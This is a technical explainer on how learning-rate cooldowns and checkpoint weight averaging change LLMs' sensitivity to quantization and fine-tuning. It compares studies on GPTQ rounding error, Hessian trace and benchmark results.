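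A 4-bit format allows only 16 values, which the program typically spaces evenly across the range of a group of 128 weights. If the weights run from −0.05 to 0.05, the values are 0.0067 apart and the typical rounding error is 0.0019 (the spacing divided by √12). With 3 bits (8 values) the typical error is 0.0041, and with 2 bits (4 values) it is 0.0096.

If the errors are small, random and independent, with variance v, the average rise in loss is about

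½ × v × trace of the Hessian

The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Quantization therefore tests how the loss changes around a checkpoint, while the checkpoint's loss is only the value at one point. Practical methods do more than plain rounding. GPTQ, the main method in the studies below, rounds part of a layer, then adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's outputs on sample text close to the original.

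### Rounding damage rises as the learning rate falls

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* applied GPTQ to hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts. It measured the relative rise in loss, so a rise from 2.00 to 2.10 nats counts as 5%.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Quantization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11T | rises early, stays roughly level on the trunk, jumps in the cooldown |
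| OpenSci | 1.3B | 1T | jumps in the cooldown |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 4T to 6T | rises slowly under cosine decay, sharply under the final linear decay |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 2.5T to 3T | rises as the rate falls |
| Apertus | 8B | 15T | large and erratic from the start, rises as the rate falls |
| Amber | 7B | 1.3T | rises after a brief loss spike and as the rate falls |

SmolLM3's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks followed the same pattern but fluctuated more. The researchers suspect numerical problems in Apertus, so its curve is weak evidence either way.

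The training data for SmolLM3 and OLMo 2 also changed near the end of training, so the researchers trained a 160M model on a single text collection. They held the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻³ and made cooled versions at six points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The error from 4-bit quantization rose sharply during every cooldown and ended at a similar level each time, regardless of how long the model had trained at the constant learning rate. Two other quantization methods showed similar trends.

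Earlier studies had attributed the damage from quantization to the amount of training text, but they compared cosine runs of different lengths, so the schedule changed along with the amount of text. The amount of text may still matter in small models trained for a very long time. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 60M-parameter models a 10% cooldown after various amounts of text, and the damage from 4-bit quantization was worst in the longest runs. The longest used 3,200 tokens per parameter, compared with about 625 for the 160M model.

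### Averages against cooldowns at 3 bits

The 160M run also provides the most direct comparison of cooled and averaged weights. The researchers used LAWA, which takes the plain mean of recent checkpoints, to average five checkpoints saved 500 steps apart. These checkpoints span only about 1% of the run, so the average is hardly out of date.

At full precision, the averages had a lower loss than the raw trunk but a higher loss than the cooled models. When quantized to 3 bits, the averages had a lower loss than every cooled model. The paper shows these losses only as curves, so it is hard to say exactly how much lower.

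The paper gives the cooldown's length as both 1,900 steps and 10% of the run, which would be about 19,000 steps. The discrepancy matters because longer cooldowns seem to make models more sensitive to rounding. In Watts and colleagues' experiments, a 20% cooldown gave the lowest loss before rounding, but a 10% cooldown gave a lower loss after rounding to 4 bits. If the 160M model's cooldowns were only 1,900 steps long, longer ones might have done better at full precision and worse after rounding.

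Averaging can also help models that have already been cooled. For the three larger OLMo 2 models, Ai2 averaged several versions that had gone through separate cooldowns, and the averaged model had a lower quantization error than any of those versions.

### Lag, noise and the number of bits

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, propose an explanation for when averaging helps. Their theory weighs the age of an average's checkpoints (lag) against the noise left in the average, where noise means how far one run strays from the mean of many runs on differently ordered text. If w₀ is the weight on the newest checkpoint, w₁ the weight on the one before and so on, then

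lag = w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ + …

noise = w₀² + w₁² + w₂² + …

The team's averages minimise noise + λ × lag². A larger λ puts more weight on recent checkpoints. With ten checkpoints, the formulas give:

| Average | Lag, in checkpoint intervals | Noise variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (LAWA, λ = 0) | 4.5 | 10% |
| Weights falling in a straight line (λ ≈ 0.006) | 3.0 | 13% |
| λ = 0.008 | 2.7 | 14% |
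| Newest checkpoint alone | 0 | 100% |

In Wang and colleagues' simplified model of GPTQ, rounding to b bits adds an error proportional to

(expected squared length of the weight vector)/(2ᵇ − 1)²

Leftover noise makes the weight vector longer, which widens the rounding steps. Going from 4 bits to 2 multiplies this part of the error by 25, so at 2 bits it is worth removing more noise even if the average lags further behind the current weights. At 4 bits, an average of more recent weights should do better.

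Experiments supported this prediction. The team trained models of 125M, 350M and 1.3B parameters on 2, 4 and 20 billion tokens, then averaged ten trunk checkpoints saved 500 steps apart. At every size, with both GPTQ and AWQ, averages with less noise tended to do better at 2 bits, while averages with less lag tended to do better at 4 bits. Each trend comes from only six averages with similar values of λ. The runs were also short. Their batch sizes imply about 15,300 steps each, so ten checkpoints cover almost 30% of training and lag matters far more than it would in a long run.

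The theory assumes that the noise in different checkpoints is independent and equally strong in every direction. To check this, the team trained a small handwritten-digit classifier with the data in 16 different orders. The noise in checkpoints 500 steps apart had a correlation of about 0.1 at all three learning rates tested. That supports the assumption for this network, but a language model may have many more directions in which noise fades slowly.

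This mechanism explains which average to choose. It doesn't explain why an average should beat a cooled model, because the theory has no term for a changing learning rate. The evidence on that point is experimental. For the 1.3B model, the team's average had a lower mean perplexity across 4, 3 and 2 bits than models cooled over the last 10% of training, with the largest lead at 2 bits. For the 125M model, the team also measured perplexity and curvature at full precision:

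| Weights | Perplexity | Loss in nats | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk, last checkpoint | 35.58 | 3.572 | 1,605 |
| Average with λ = 0.008 | 31.79 | 3.459 | 1,385 |
| Cooled to 1% of the peak rate | 31.31 | 3.444 | 1,859 |
| Cooled to zero | 31.38 | 3.446 | 1,859 |

Averaging the weights reduced the loss by 88% as much as the better cooldown did. But cooling raised the trace by 16%, while averaging lowered it by 14%, so by this measure the averaged and cooled models are further from each other than either is from the raw trunk checkpoint.

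The rounding formula shows how the ranking can then reverse. The cooled model's loss is 0.015 nats lower before rounding, but its trace is 474 higher, so it falls behind once the typical rounding error exceeds √(2 × 0.015/474), or about 0.008. In the example group of weights above, the error passes that threshold at 2 bits but not at 3 or 4. The crossover will vary, since GPTQ's errors aren't independent and the formula fails for large errors. In the 160M model, averages were already ahead at 3 bits.

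Cooldown and averaging both remove noise from a trunk checkpoint, but they produce measurably different weights, so we can't treat either result as the clean version of that checkpoint. The choice between them matters most for measurements that involve changing the weights. For example, an LLC estimate made with a strong pull depends heavily on curvature, so it could differ between a cooled model and an averaged one even if both have learned the same things.

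### Could weight scale and outliers explain the difference?

Someone who studies features or circuits might reasonably object that the damage from rounding depends on details unrelated to either. Suppose a group of 128 weights ranges from −0.02 to 0.02, and one of them grows to 0.10. The range triples, so the rounding step also triples and the squared errors grow ninefold. The other 127 weights are then rounded less accurately, even though they haven't changed.

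Changing the weights can change the damage from quantization without changing how the model behaves before it is quantized. If one layer doubles a number it outputs and the next layer halves it, the model's outputs stay the same but the weights round differently. Some quantization methods rescale or rotate the weights for this reason. Wang and colleagues' theory also depends on the length of the weight vector, so part of averaging's advantage could come from a shorter vector rather than a flatter loss landscape.

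Several results suggest that scale and outliers aren't the main cause of the damage from cooldowns. Watts and colleagues added random noise directly to the weights and found that shorter cooldowns and higher peak learning rates made models more tolerant of both this noise and 4-bit rounding. A few outliers can make a rounding grid much coarser but should barely affect the response to random noise. A uniform change of scale can alter the response to noise of a fixed size, but it shouldn't affect rounding in the same way because the grid stretches with the weights. Curvature is a simpler explanation for a change in tolerance to both noise and rounding.

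The 160M experiments in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* also suggest that the size of the rounding errors is not the main problem. Among cooled models, those trained with a higher peak learning rate were further from their rounded versions in weight space, yet rounding raised their loss less. Switching to AdamC, a variant of AdamW that changed the overall length of the weights during training, hardly changed the quantization error. The trace, measured before any rounding, stayed level on the trunk and rose in each cooldown, much as the quantization error did.

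None of these controls compared a cooled model with an average. Researchers could do so by rotating the hidden states of both models in a way that spreads out the outliers but leaves the outputs unchanged, and then rounding them. If the averaged model still did better, outliers would be an unlikely cause of the difference.

Quantization results show that cooled and averaged weights respond differently to small changes, but they don't show that a probe or a sparse dictionary would find anything different in the two models. The loss around a model can become steeper while every feature keeps its direction and every circuit performs the same function.

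### Fine-tuning models whose learning rate never fell

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and models that skipped the cooldown seem to perform slightly better after it. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* trained 1B and 8B models with Llama 3's architecture on 350 and 500 billion tokens respectively, and another set of 1B models on 2 trillion. In each set, one model kept a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and six others lowered it along a WSD, linear or cosine schedule to zero or to 10% of the peak. The researchers fine-tuned each model on instructions at a range of learning rates and kept the version with the best score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. The final score averages AlpacaEval with tests of truthfulness and general knowledge.

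| Model | Pretraining loss, no decay and WSD to zero | Score after fine-tuning, no decay and WSD to zero | Best of the six decayed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350B tokens | 2.431, 2.360 | 54.4, 53.1 | 54.1 |
| 8B, 500B tokens | 2.119, 2.005 | 55.0, 53.6 | 53.9 |
| 1B, 2T tokens | 2.625, 2.577 | 50.4, 49.4 | 49.7 |

The model without decay came first each time despite its higher pretraining loss, but by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. The first 1B result is especially weak because the decayed 1B models differ from each other by a full point. In the first two rows, the model without decay also scored lower on general knowledge than the model cooled to zero with WSD, by 0.8 points at 1B and 1.0 at 8B.

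A second experiment added a stage of specially chosen data before fine-tuning. Two of its 8B models shared a trunk and all their training text, and differed only in whether the learning rate fell during this stage. After fine-tuning, the constant-rate model averaged 44.7 on seven tests and the cooled one 42.2. The constant-rate model's lead came entirely from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, on which it scored 54.7 and the cooled model 34.5. On the other six tests, the cooled model averaged slightly higher, 43.5 to 43.0. Before fine-tuning, the constant-rate model had scored 52.8 on GSM8K and the cooled one 53.9, so the cooldown seems to have made the model's math ability more fragile. However, the earlier GSM8K test used more worked examples in the prompt, so the scores before and after fine-tuning aren't strictly comparable.

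The researchers attribute the advantage to a flatter loss landscape. In the 1B models, learning-rate decay raised the Hessian trace, a measure of curvature, two- to threefold, and models with a higher trace tended to score lower after fine-tuning (r = −0.709). With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

Fine-tuning could also act as a late cooldown. In the main test, the best starting rate for fine-tuning both constant-rate models was 3 × 10⁻⁴, the same as their pretraining rate, and it fell to zero along a cosine curve. Fine-tuning would therefore have removed much of the trunk's noise, while the decayed models had little left to remove. This explanation works less well for the two 8B models with the large gap in math, because both were fine-tuned from a rate of only 10⁻⁶, which gives the trunk's noise little time to fade.

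The fine-tuning learning rate also affects comparisons of model internals before and after fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* fine-tuned four 1B models at several rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. At higher rates, the hidden states rotated further from the base model's, and the models lost more of their general abilities. In Gemma 3, the features of a sparse dictionary also drifted more at higher rates. If a trunk checkpoint and its cooled version are each fine-tuned at their own best rate, some of the difference in their features may come from the rates.

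Watts and colleagues measured fragility more directly by fine-tuning their 60M models on code and recording how much the loss on the original kind of text rose for a given loss on code. A cooldown over 5% of training, the shortest they tried, gave the best trade-off, although a 20% cooldown had given the best base model. For averaged weights, the closest evidence is that Tian and colleagues' merged model kept its lead over the decayed one after fine-tuning.

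Cooled models can also differ from one another in the same way. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it for another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate, once with AdamW and once with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), using the same data and schedule. SAM computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions. The two models averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on benchmarks, but the SAM model lost 31% less of its benchmark performance after fine-tuning on math problems and 40% less after 4-bit quantization. It had no advantage after fine-tuning on music data. The result of a cooldown therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the length and data, even when benchmark scores barely change.
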